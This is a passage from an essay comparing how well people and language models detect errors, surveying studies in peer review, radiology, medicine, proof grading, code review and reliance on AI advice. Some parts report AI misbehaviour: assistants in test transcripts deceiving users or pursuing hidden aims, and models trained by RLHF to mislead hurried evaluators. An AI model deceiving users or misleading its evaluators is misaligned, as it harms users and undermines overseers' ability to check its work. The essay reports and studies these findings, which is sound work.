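When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It is a clearer example of missing an error than peer review, where a reviewer may not know enough statistics, because people here have the knowledge they need and see the mistake as soon as someone points to the name. A common explanation is that readers compare a question only roughly with what they remember, and accept a word if it fits well enough. Moses fits well because he is also an Old Testament figure with a story about water. People notice the error when the name fits badly.

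Panko uses a similar example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? About half of people immediately say ten cents, though they could easily work out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Kahneman's explanation is that people quickly solve a simpler problem and give its answer instead. People can't tell from the quick answer how well founded it is, so they feel no need to check it.

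In both cases an able person misses an error that is easy to see afterwards, so missing an error is weaker evidence that someone lacks the ability to detect it. The GPT-3 models in the grammar experiments also had information that did not show in their yes-or-no answers. The causes may be quite different, though, since a reader who overlooks "Moses" isn't failing to turn knowledge into a yes-or-no answer.

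How well an error is disguised depends on who is reading. Defenders of a difference in kind argue that people miss errors disguised to trap them, such as "Moses", whereas models miss obvious ones, such as glue on a pizza. This argument has some merit, but *M-GATE* kept the sentences that misled models, much as a psychologist chooses "Moses" because the name misleads people. A test made up only of Moses questions would give a poor impression of human reading. Concluding that people or models have an ability the other lacks would require testing both on errors that were not selected for fooling either.

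### Familiar errors and the institutions that catch them

Those who believe in a difference in kind can accept every figure so far and reply that human mistakes follow patterns, which people have had a long time to learn. Schneier and Sanders make this argument about institutions, using the example of casinos that rotate dealers. A reader makes it about individuals in an unsigned comment on the dialogue at Astral Codex Ten, arguing that over a lifetime we learn to predict other people, partly by asking what we would do in their place, and that almost none of this helps with an "alien intelligence". On this argument, a person who misses two thirds of the errors may still be safer to rely on than a model that misses fewer, because others know where to look for what the person missed.

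People do miss some kinds of error more than others. Panko roughly estimates that they catch 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in a spreadsheet's overall design, such as leaving out a cost. Software companies have built procedures around this kind of knowledge. The formal inspections that Fagan described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* give each participant a defined role and sort the errors found into categories, so that a company can use them to improve its process. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 experienced professionals tested a small program by seven methods, and the most effective methods used pairs who worked separately and then combined their findings. Journals can also add a specialist reviewer. The randomised trial *Statistical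 Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* found that manuscripts improved more when a statistician joined the two clinical reviewers, though the benefit might have come from having a third reviewer of any kind. The trial found no clear benefit from checklists.

But these institutions catch fewer errors than the rejoinder suggests. Groups of code inspectors miss 20% to 30%. Three inspectors who each caught a random half of the errors would together catch 87.5%, so the groups' actual rate of 70% to 80% suggests that inspectors tend to miss the same ones. Two journal reviewers who each caught a random 29% would together find about half, and probably less in practice for the same reason. Knowing the pattern doesn't always help either. People still overlook omissions, even though Panko knows that they do. Auditors and other inspectors examined 85 spreadsheets that organisations were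 using, spending days at a time on some, and found errors in 94% of them.

The rejoinder is strongest as practical advice. An editor who knows how junior reporters go wrong has good reason to be more careful with a program whose failures she can't predict. The rejoinder is much weaker as an argument about abilities, because it concerns which errors people and models make and how well others anticipate them, while the dispute is about which errors each can detect. We could also become more familiar with models' mistakes by studying them, as software companies studied programmers' mistakes.

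Models' errors may already be getting somewhat less strange. Richardson et al., in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, gave models logic problems based on a theory of human reasoning that predicts which fallacies people will commit. In a typical example, people are told that a hand of cards contains a king and an ace, or else it contains a queen. They are then told that it contains a king. Many conclude that there is an ace, although the hand might hold a king and a queen but no ace.

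The models that people rated more highly in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the predicted human fallacies. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, and one set of logic problems isn't enough to show whether model mistakes in general are becoming more human. Reversing the order of the premises made the fallacies less common in many of the models, as it does in people. This is some evidence that models' mistakes aren't scattered at random, which should make them easier to predict. They won't necessarily be easier to catch, since a reader who would have inferred the ace from the king is likely to accept the same conclusion from a model.

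## The case that people and models catch different errors

A third view is that neither people nor models are better checkers overall, because each catches errors that the other misses. A person and a model can catch the same share of errors but not the same ones, so the useful question is which errors each one misses. Udell (2026), in *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, says that AI review complements human review but isn't interchangeable with it, and recommends using AI as a second reader. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, describe the hope that if people and models make different kinds of errors, a good way of combining their judgements could outperform either alone.

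On the third view, people and models catch different errors, a claim that can be tested by having both check the same material. The view leaves open whether they differ in kind or in degree. A proofreader who is good at spelling and one who is good at arithmetic have different blind spots, though each could learn what the other knows.

### How much two checkers catch together

Suppose that checkers A and B each catch 60% of the errors in a document. If they miss exactly the same errors, they catch 60% together, and the second checker was a waste of time. If their misses are independent, B catches 60% of the 40% that A missed, so together they catch 84%. If they never miss the same error, they catch everything. In general,

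$$c_{\text{together}} = c_A + c_B - c_{\text{both}}$$

where $c_{\text{both}}$ is the share of errors that both of them catch (36% in the independent case). Two catch rates alone can't tell us whether the pair would catch 60% or 100%.

Using two checkers also increases false alarms. If A and B each wrongly flag 10% of correct items, independently of each other, together they wrongly flag 19%. A single checker with the sensitivity of A or B would do worse. By the signal detection formula, it would have to wrongly flag about 29% of correct items to catch the same 84% of errors.

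Independence is a strong assumption, because some errors are harder than others for everybody. Suppose two checkers each catch 90% of the easier half of the errors and 30% of the harder half, and their misses are independent within each half. Each catches 60% overall, but together they catch 75%, instead of the 84% they would catch if their misses were independent across all the errors.

The third view also requires comparing human-model pairs with pairs of people. Two people miss different errors as well, which is why journals use more than one referee. A model has distinctive blind spots only if it and a person catch fewer of the same errors than two people do. Udell cites a study by Liang and colleagues of AI feedback on research papers, which found that AI and human comments overlapped about as much as comments from two humans. If that holds for errors too, a model would add about as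 much as another human reviewer. That could help an editor who is short of reviewers, but it's weak support for the idea that models detect errors people can't.

### Reviews of the same research papers

The largest trial of people and models on the same papers took place at AAAI's 2026 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI system examined each paper in five stages, from the framing of the problem to the significance of the results. It could run code and search the web, and it critiqued and revised its first draft. Each AI review cost less than a dollar.

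Authors and programme committee members then rated the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The organisers received 5,834 responses, about a third of them on AI reviews. The AI reviews had higher average ratings on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) on identifying technical errors. But respondents also rated them as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

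Two questions to committee members directly addressed the third view. On the first, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. On the second, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would likely have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Udell, like Biswas and colleagues, takes these answers as a sign that the two kinds of review complement each other.

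These are opinions about reviews, though, not counts of errors caught. Nobody knew how many errors the papers contained, and the respondents had to imagine what some human reviewer would have noticed. They had also chosen to respond and knew which review was AI-generated. Authors answered a more concrete question, whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviews of their paper had left out. Of them, 34.4% agreed and 37.6% disagreed.

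"Points" aren't always errors, either. A reviewer who fails to see that a paper is unoriginal has missed something important, but not a mistake in the paper. In the written comments specific to the pilot, the most common complaint was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The organisers also planted 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. Their program found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, which fits the complaint. Models wrote all the reviews in this test, so it doesn't show how human reviewers would have done on the same flaws.

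Some apparent blind spots may come from disagreement about what is worth mentioning. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 students and several models rate image descriptions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each description contained one deliberate error. With the picture in view, the students rated descriptions with the wrong clothing colour about 20 points lower than those with the wrong age. GPT-4o rated the two about the same. If a person and a model weigh errors this differently, each may leave out an error that the other reports, even when both have noticed it.

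### Doctors and models on the same records

In medicine, researchers have planted errors and counted the catches. For *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), Gertz and colleagues collected 200 reports and inserted 150 errors into half of them. The errors included omissions, insertions, misspellings and confusions of left and right. Six radiologists and GPT-4 then checked the reports, with these results:

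| Checker | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Best single radiologist | 94.7% |
| Two senior radiologists, on average | 89.3% |
| GPT-4 | 82.7% |
| Two attending physicians, on average | 80.0% |
| Two residents, on average | 80.0% |

Only the best radiologist did significantly better than GPT-4, which took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human reader took 25. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* presents this as a draw, which is fair for the averages. But the third view, that people and models catch different errors, depends on which errors each one missed, and the totals don't show that. GPT-4 missed 26 errors and the best radiologist missed 8. If GPT-4 also missed all 8 of those, it would have added nothing to the radiologist's work, but if it caught them all, the two together would have caught all 150 errors.

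Newer tests of models on radiology reports disagree. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* describes a test using four faulty copies of each of 256 reports. Each copy contained a single error, such as a mislabelled body part, a physiologically impossible finding or an inappropriate recommendation. Catching these takes some medical knowledge, whereas a careful reader could find many of Gertz's misspellings without any, which may explain part of the difference in results. *RadCLARE* describes a program that did better on errors nobody had planted, finding 437 of the 506 (86%) that two radiologists had identified in 1,000 finished reports. Because the radiologists supplied the answer key, the program could get no credit for a real error that both of them had missed, so the test can't show whether it catches errors that people miss.

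The errors a checker can catch also depend on what information it has. If a report says "left" throughout but the scan shows the right side, neither a person nor a model can detect the error from the text alone. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a prototype that looked for such mix-ups and was 97.4% accurate from the text and 98.3% accurate when it could also query the image. The small improvement came from access to the scan.

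*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors and models on patient notes, some adapted from medical exam questions and some from hospital records. Each note was either correct or contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Models checked 925 notes, and two doctors checked 569 of them. The table gives the accuracy figures for the doctors and two of the models. The other columns are rough calculations from those figures and the published catch rates for each type of error. They assume that about half of the notes the doctors saw contained an error.

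| Checker | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 81% | 22% | 1.7 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 71% | 28% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 63% | 22% | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 95% | 62% | 1.4 |

OpenAI's o1-preview caught far more errors than either doctor but was the least accurate of the four, because it flagged nearly four in five notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that doctors outperform models at this task. The results for sensitivity are more mixed, with o1-preview between the two doctors and Claude level with the weaker one. These models are now old, and two doctors are a very small sample.

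One of the notes describes a woman with heartburn, anaemia and a racing pulse. According to the answer key, her doctor should have referred her for an endoscopy instead of testing her stool for blood. Doctor 2 and Claude passed the note as correct. Doctor 1 thought she needed a follow-up to an earlier biopsy, and o1-preview objected to a sentence about her vitamin supplements. All four missed the error, so pairing either doctor with either model would not have helped this patient. Doctor 1 and o1-preview would still be credited with a catch in a study that scored only whether they flagged the note as containing an error.

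### Blind spots by type of error

Catch rates for separate types of error give some idea of who misses what, even without figures for overlap. In the medical notes, o1-preview had a higher catch rate than both doctors on every one of the five types, though its readiness to flag would have produced that pattern without any special skill. The clearest differences were between the two sources of notes. Claude and Doctor 2 were less accurate on the notes from exam questions, and o1-preview and Doctor 1 were less accurate on those from hospital records. So the checkers did have different weak spots, but the line between them didn't run between people and machines. (Most later work on medical error detection relies on these notes, which *MedErrBench* (2026) criticises for covering one language and too few types of error.)

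In *Automatic Error Detection*, Fioravanti, Forti and Spina (2024) report a similar pattern from a small study of errors that learners of Italian made unprompted. They gave native speakers, advanced learners and four chatbots of the time texts by intermediate learners in which three linguists had found 47 grammar errors. Native speakers caught 90% of the errors, and 93% of their flags were right. Gemini caught more errors than the advanced learners (71% against 63%), but only 59% of its flags were right, compared with 94% of the advanced learners' flags.

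The most common error in those texts was a wrong preposition. Native speakers identified 88% of these errors, advanced learners 47% and the chatbots between 6% and 12%. Prepositions are notoriously hard for foreigners, so this looks more like a type of error that weaker checkers, human or machine, tend to miss than a weakness specific to machines. The texts contained only 47 errors in all, so the figures for each type are based on a handful of cases. Current models would probably do much better.

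Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Detects Better?*, come closer to the third view. They put 346 questions containing misinformation to five models and 251 people. The models were generally more accurate, but their answers lacked depth when the task required reasoning. The researchers conclude that models rely on statistical patterns and people on context and knowledge of the subject. Even if that is right, two checkers can work differently and still miss the same errors.

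### Graders of the same proofs

Mathematics offers a more carefully controlled comparison. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for competition problems. Thirteen judges graded the proofs as correct or incorrect, and marked 43% correct. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. To check how reliable the verdicts were, a second judge graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed with the first on 90.4% of them.

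If each judge errs at the same rate $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives an error rate of about 5%. When GPT-5 graded proofs, its verdicts matched the human ones 90.8% of the time, and Dekoninck and colleagues call this on a par with human performance.

Whether that's right depends on how much GPT-5's errors overlap with the judges'. If GPT-5 errs independently of the judges, the same reasoning gives it an error rate just under 5%, as good as theirs. If it makes every mistake the judges make, because the same fallacies fool it, those 5% of proofs don't count against it, and its true error rate is about 14%. If it is right wherever the judges are wrong, its true error rate is about 4%, and some of its apparent mistakes are corrections. Agreement with people can't distinguish these cases. The third view predicts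 the last case, and most people would want to know if the second were true.

After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing the human judges a list of possible problems written by another model, o4-mini, without a verdict. The judges said this made them faster and better at finding errors. The researchers tested whether the lists had moved the judges' verdicts towards o4-mini's and found no significant change. Even so, most of the verdicts probably come from people who had some help from a model.

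When two judges disagreed, the cause was usually an error that one of them had overlooked. So a second person could catch errors that the first missed, even though the judges had similar training and the same instructions. An experiment on the third view would have to show that GPT-5 is better than another judge at catching the errors that one judge misses.

### Whether mixed teams reach the gain

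If people and models have different blind spots, a team of one person and one model should catch more errors than either alone. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using models now several generations old. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on mistakes in programs, and compared it with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

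The researchers tested reviewers on two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and tried to choose ones that a model critic would miss at least one time in three. The second contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that a human rater had already caught. Both sets favored the human reviewers, since the inserted bugs were meant to get past a model and a person had already found the natural ones. Still, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, and raters preferred model-written reviews of the natural bugs to human ones in 63% of cases.

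McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the human reviewers' lower score to three causes. The most important was that the reviewers wrote fewer comments, followed by their unfamiliarity with particular subjects or software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. The number of comments depends partly on a reviewer's threshold for reporting a problem. The models caught a larger share of individual bugs, but in doing so they also reported bugs that weren't there. Longer reviews were more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints.

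In the teams, a reviewer started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, delete or change them or add new ones. Teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. This improvement came mainly from reviewers removing false alarms, not from the person and the model finding different bugs, since reviewers often deleted comments and more rarely added any. They might have found other bugs if they had read the code before seeing the model's comments. The result supports a division of labour in which the model searches for bugs and the person judges what it finds.

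Xu and colleagues looked for gains over a much wider range of tasks. They tested 420 people and GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts and long texts, and on transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. Most of the tasks involved answering questions rather than finding errors, but the transcript task was close to error-checking because participants had to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. On 952 test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then used the human answer wherever the model's confidence in its own was low, and the best version of this rule was right 69.3% of the time.

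A gain of 0.4 points is too small for a study of this size to distinguish from luck. The gain was so small because people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of items. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 15.5% (half of the 31.1% that the model got wrong). People and the model therefore tended to fail on the same items, partly because some questions were very hard for everyone. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78%, nine points above the model alone, but the actual rule achieved hardly any of that gain.

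It failed because the model's confidence did not reliably show when it needed help. On the deception transcripts, confidence separated the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones no better than chance. Yet these transcripts gave Xu and colleagues their clearest signs that people and the model miss different errors. In one set, where the assistant had a hidden aim, people caught it coaxing a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the model caught suspicious links disguised as educational resources. In another set, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the model noticed wrong amounts hidden in routine work.

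The second set is weaker evidence than it looks. People and the model disagreed on 60% of its transcripts, but on a yes-or-no question one side must be right whenever the two disagree. Someone guessing at random would, on average, be right on half of the questions the model got wrong. People were right on only 42% of these transcripts, so much of their help may have been chance. The first set is more convincing because people and the model each got over 80% right, although it had only 60 test items.

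The researchers also showed participants the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where the model was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. About two thirds of the additional correct answers came on the minority of items that the model had got right. On the items it had got wrong, accuracy rose by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant, and participants adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time. Showing people the model's answers thus made their answers more like the model's, reducing the independence that a second checker is supposed to provide.

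Another method had the model divide each question into parts and hand off those it was unsure about. This helped with some searches and long texts but failed badly on the transcripts. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, and none of them involved checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

A different team might do better. The participants weren't experts, and GPT-5-mini was a small model even when the study began. Participants could also consult the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, and this may have led them to make some of the same mistakes as the model. Xu and colleagues planned their study using figures from an earlier study of factual questions by Jain and colleagues. In that study, people were right 80.6% of the time, the model 87.7%, and the combination 89.3%. The people were much closer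 to the model in accuracy than in Xu and colleagues' study, and the gain from combining them was larger, but it was still less than two percentage points over the model alone.

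## Whether people catch the mistakes of language models

People in Xu and colleagues' study adopted the model's suggestion on most of the items it had got wrong. Several larger experiments have found the same over-reliance, but most of them test how people take advice rather than how well they check for mistakes. They give people a problem and a model's answer and record what people do with it. Someone who adopts a wrong answer may have missed the mistake, or may have doubted the answer but had no better one. Some people never meant to check. Fewer studies tell people to look for mistakes and count the ones they find.

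### Taking wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven reasoning problems like the bat-and-ball problem. Most could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, alongside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and a tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People who had it solved 71.0% of the problems when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident than people without it (77% versus 65%), and those who received more wrong answers weren't noticeably less confident.

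Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a model's answer with hardly any scrutiny. The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that many people give anyway. Someone who thinks the ball costs ten cents, and then reads that it costs ten cents, has not surrendered a better judgement. The fall in accuracy is a fairer measure of the damage. In the second experiment, with no time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 20.4% of the problems when it was wrong, whereas participants solved 46.9% of the problems they had to do without it. (People who choose to use a chatbot might be weaker reasoners to begin with, but they did as well as the others on a separate reasoning test.)

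These are the flagging rates in the three experiments for people who consulted the chatbot, if we count rejecting an answer as flagging it. We calculated the last column from the other two using the formula for $d'$.

| Experiment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
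| Third, no incentives | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

Without incentives, people could hardly tell the chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones. With thirty seconds per problem, they seem not to have told them apart at all, though some rejections may only mean that people ran out of time. Their best figure was 0.6. Dentella and colleagues concluded from about the same figure that early models were insensitive to grammar, but the tasks are so different that the match is a coincidence. A figure of 0.6 does not show that people are unable to notice a wrong sum, and the third experiment gives good reason to think they can. Some participants in it earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected twice as many wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they had become more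 sensitive to errors, not just more suspicious.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, so that no wrong answer would be tempting. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions that the chosen model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Newer models often got five of the six right, so the results show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often they are likely to get them.

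Participants could always decline to answer. Without the model, and with no money at stake, they declined 17% to 44% of the time, depending on the experiment. With the model, they declined 1% to 6% of the time. The share of questions they got right fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Their confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The results were similar whether the model's answer appeared automatically or people had to ask for it.

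A person who never saw the film cannot check the answer about the turtle's colour, and the sensible reply is "I don't know", so accepting the wrong colour is not quite a failure to catch an error. But the fall in right answers shows that some people gave up knowledge they had. If the two groups knew the same amount, as random assignment should ensure, at least two thirds of the answers people would have got right by themselves became wrong. Some of those right answers would have been lucky guesses or faint memories, which are easy to abandon.

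### Wrong advice against answers people were sure of

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how students respond to wrong advice that contradicts their firm beliefs. Students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The students' instructions warned them that the model might be wrong and told them to think critically.

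In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, some students met a model that argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and others met one that argued for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth conversation the model always argued against a right answer, the one the student had been surest of (95% sure, on average). Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. This is how often they gave up the right answer:

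| | After four conversations with a right model | After four conversations with a wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The two figures without feedback are close enough for the difference to be chance. So a model that had been wrong every time could still talk about half of the students out of a correct answer they were nearly certain of, and four bad conversations had not put them on their guard. Feedback protected students from the bad model, but it made them more vulnerable to a good one that then went wrong. That may be the more relevant danger with current models, which are usually right. (Each figure rests on about 50 students, so none of them is precise.)

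In a fourth experiment, researchers told both GPT-5 and human advisers which answer to defend. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 65%. In the last conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. People seem to recognise a bad argument more easily when it comes from another person than when it comes from a model, but the study was too small to establish that the gap between true and false answers differed between human advisers and GPT-5. The human advisers' messages were also about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and many advisers didn't believe the answer they were defending.

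Expertise only partly protects people from a language model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases with a model's recommendations to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for those who saw only sound recommendations. If the errors did not lower accuracy on the other three cases, they lowered it by about 23 points on the three faulty ones. That is a serious loss, but it also means the doctors resisted much of the bad advice.

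### Being asked to check

*EduPanel* (2026) reports a more direct test. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and said how far they agreed with each rating. Some ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, for a $d'$ of about 1.1. That is close to the best result in Shaw and Nave's experiments, even though the experts weren't paid for each error they caught. They caught larger errors more often, finding 55% of the ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those that were off by two.

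The experts rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the machine's. That was often right in their case, but a study that looks only at final answers can miss errors that people noticed. Jones and colleagues also found that people could notice mistakes without acting on them. In their second experiment, which gave no feedback, students said afterwards that the always-wrong model had made more mistakes than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet the two models had been about equally persuasive in the last conversation, at 89% and 90%.

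Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, tested whether people could judge a model's answers from its explanations. Participants read a question and the model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy and distinguished right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance. The models' own internal probabilities distinguished them considerably better. But many of the questions needed specialist knowledge that the participants didn't have, so the study tested what people know as much as how carefully they check.

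In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) had people mark models' answers on tasks ranging from addition and anagrams to science questions. People marked roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct, including some on easy questions. The study also found that earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers. The models tested are now obsolete, but a checker has more work to do when a model always answers, because an evasive reply can't mislead anyone.

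These catch rates range from poor to quite good, and they depend heavily on what the checker already knows. They aren't evidence that people are generally unable to notice machine errors. A person who can add will usually find a wrong sum if she adds it up again, but the advice experiments mostly show that people don't recheck.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found that most were aware that models make mistakes, so ignorance of this is unlikely to be the main reason people miss them. Many respondents said that they checked models' answers, for example against other sources online. People may overstate how often they do this, and knowing that a model sometimes errs isn't enough to identify which answer to doubt.

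One reason people miss models' mistakes is that they take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy, though it is a much weaker sign in a model's text than in a person's. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of models' explanations and found that longer ones made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the same kind of wrong answer persuaded 42% of students when a conversation supported it and 17% when it was stated alone. The conversation also gave reasons, so fluency can't explain the whole difference.

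Training can make a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied training that rewards a model for answers human evaluators approve of. They gave people a few minutes each to judge answers to questions about long passages and programs written to solve set problems. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The training rewarded whatever convinced a hurried evaluator, which included picking evidence more skillfully and writing code that was harder to read. Developers now also use rewards that a computer can verify, which don't have this weakness, but many kinds of answer can't be checked this way.

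A second mechanism is anchoring. People who see a value before forming their own judgement tend to start from it and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical answer was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. A model's answer is a much more sensible starting point than a number from a wheel. Anchoring would explain why Marcoccia and colleagues got the same result when nobody had asked for the advice. It can't explain why some students changed their minds, because they had committed to their own answers before seeing the model's, and anchoring on those answers should have made them less likely to switch. People normally give advice too little weight, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out,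 and move only about a third of the way towards it.

Checking also costs time, and it may not be worth it. Suppose that 1 answer in 20 is wrong, that checking takes five minutes, and that it finds half of the errors. The checker then has to go through 40 answers, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, for each error caught. If the model improves until 1 answer in 100 is wrong, each catch costs 16 hours and 40 minutes. In general, checking pays when

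$$b\,c\,L > k$$

where $b$ is the base rate of errors, $c$ the catch rate, $L$ the loss from an error that gets through and $k$ the cost of one check. For a dinner recipe the sum usually favours not checking, and for a drug dose it usually favours checking. Much of what looks like gullibility in experiments may be a reasonable unwillingness to work hard at a film quiz for no reward. The effect of even small payments supports this. When Marcoccia and colleagues offered ten cents for each right answer and took away ten for each wrong one, people asked the model for advice less often and got more answers right. They still did worse than people who had no model, so either ten cents was too little or effort is not the whole explanation.

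The fourth mechanism is that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are trying to find it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group traced most of the increase to a change of threshold. People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there, and they also raise fewer false alarms.

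If reading for errors works the same way, people catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use than in experiments. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the model in the film quiz was nearly always wrong, so participants had far more chances to become suspicious than an ordinary user has. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of usually correct advice remains untested. A more accurate model would still leave fewer undetected errors overall. At Wolfe's rates, someone checking 1,000 items would miss 16 errors if 1 item in 10 were wrong and 3 if 1 in 100 were, though they would be about twice as likely to miss any given error in the second case.

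### Right answers that people reject

People also reject correct answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiments without a time limit, participants rejected between 7% and 20% of the chatbot's correct answers. They didn't necessarily distrust the chatbot, since someone who works through the problem and gets it wrong will also reject the right answer.

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, arguing with the model helped students tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When the model only stated its answer, students accepted about a quarter of the right answers and about a third of the wrong ones, so they couldn't tell which to trust. In the early conversations without feedback, they accepted 81% of the right answers that the model defended against their own confident wrong ones, and 48% of the wrong answers. Argument therefore made wrong answers more persuasive, but it helped right ones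 much more, presumably because a false position is harder to defend. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it doesn't separate the effect of an answer's truth from the effect of the model's record up to that point, so it needs repeating.

People who are too wary of errors can also miss out on a tool that would have helped them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task worth 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Based on the observed success rate alone, the chance was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Bids therefore fell by 6 cents when the value fell by 20, and people undervalued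 the tool most when it had failed only once. Their low bids may have been partly reasonable, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and might have expected to do that badly.

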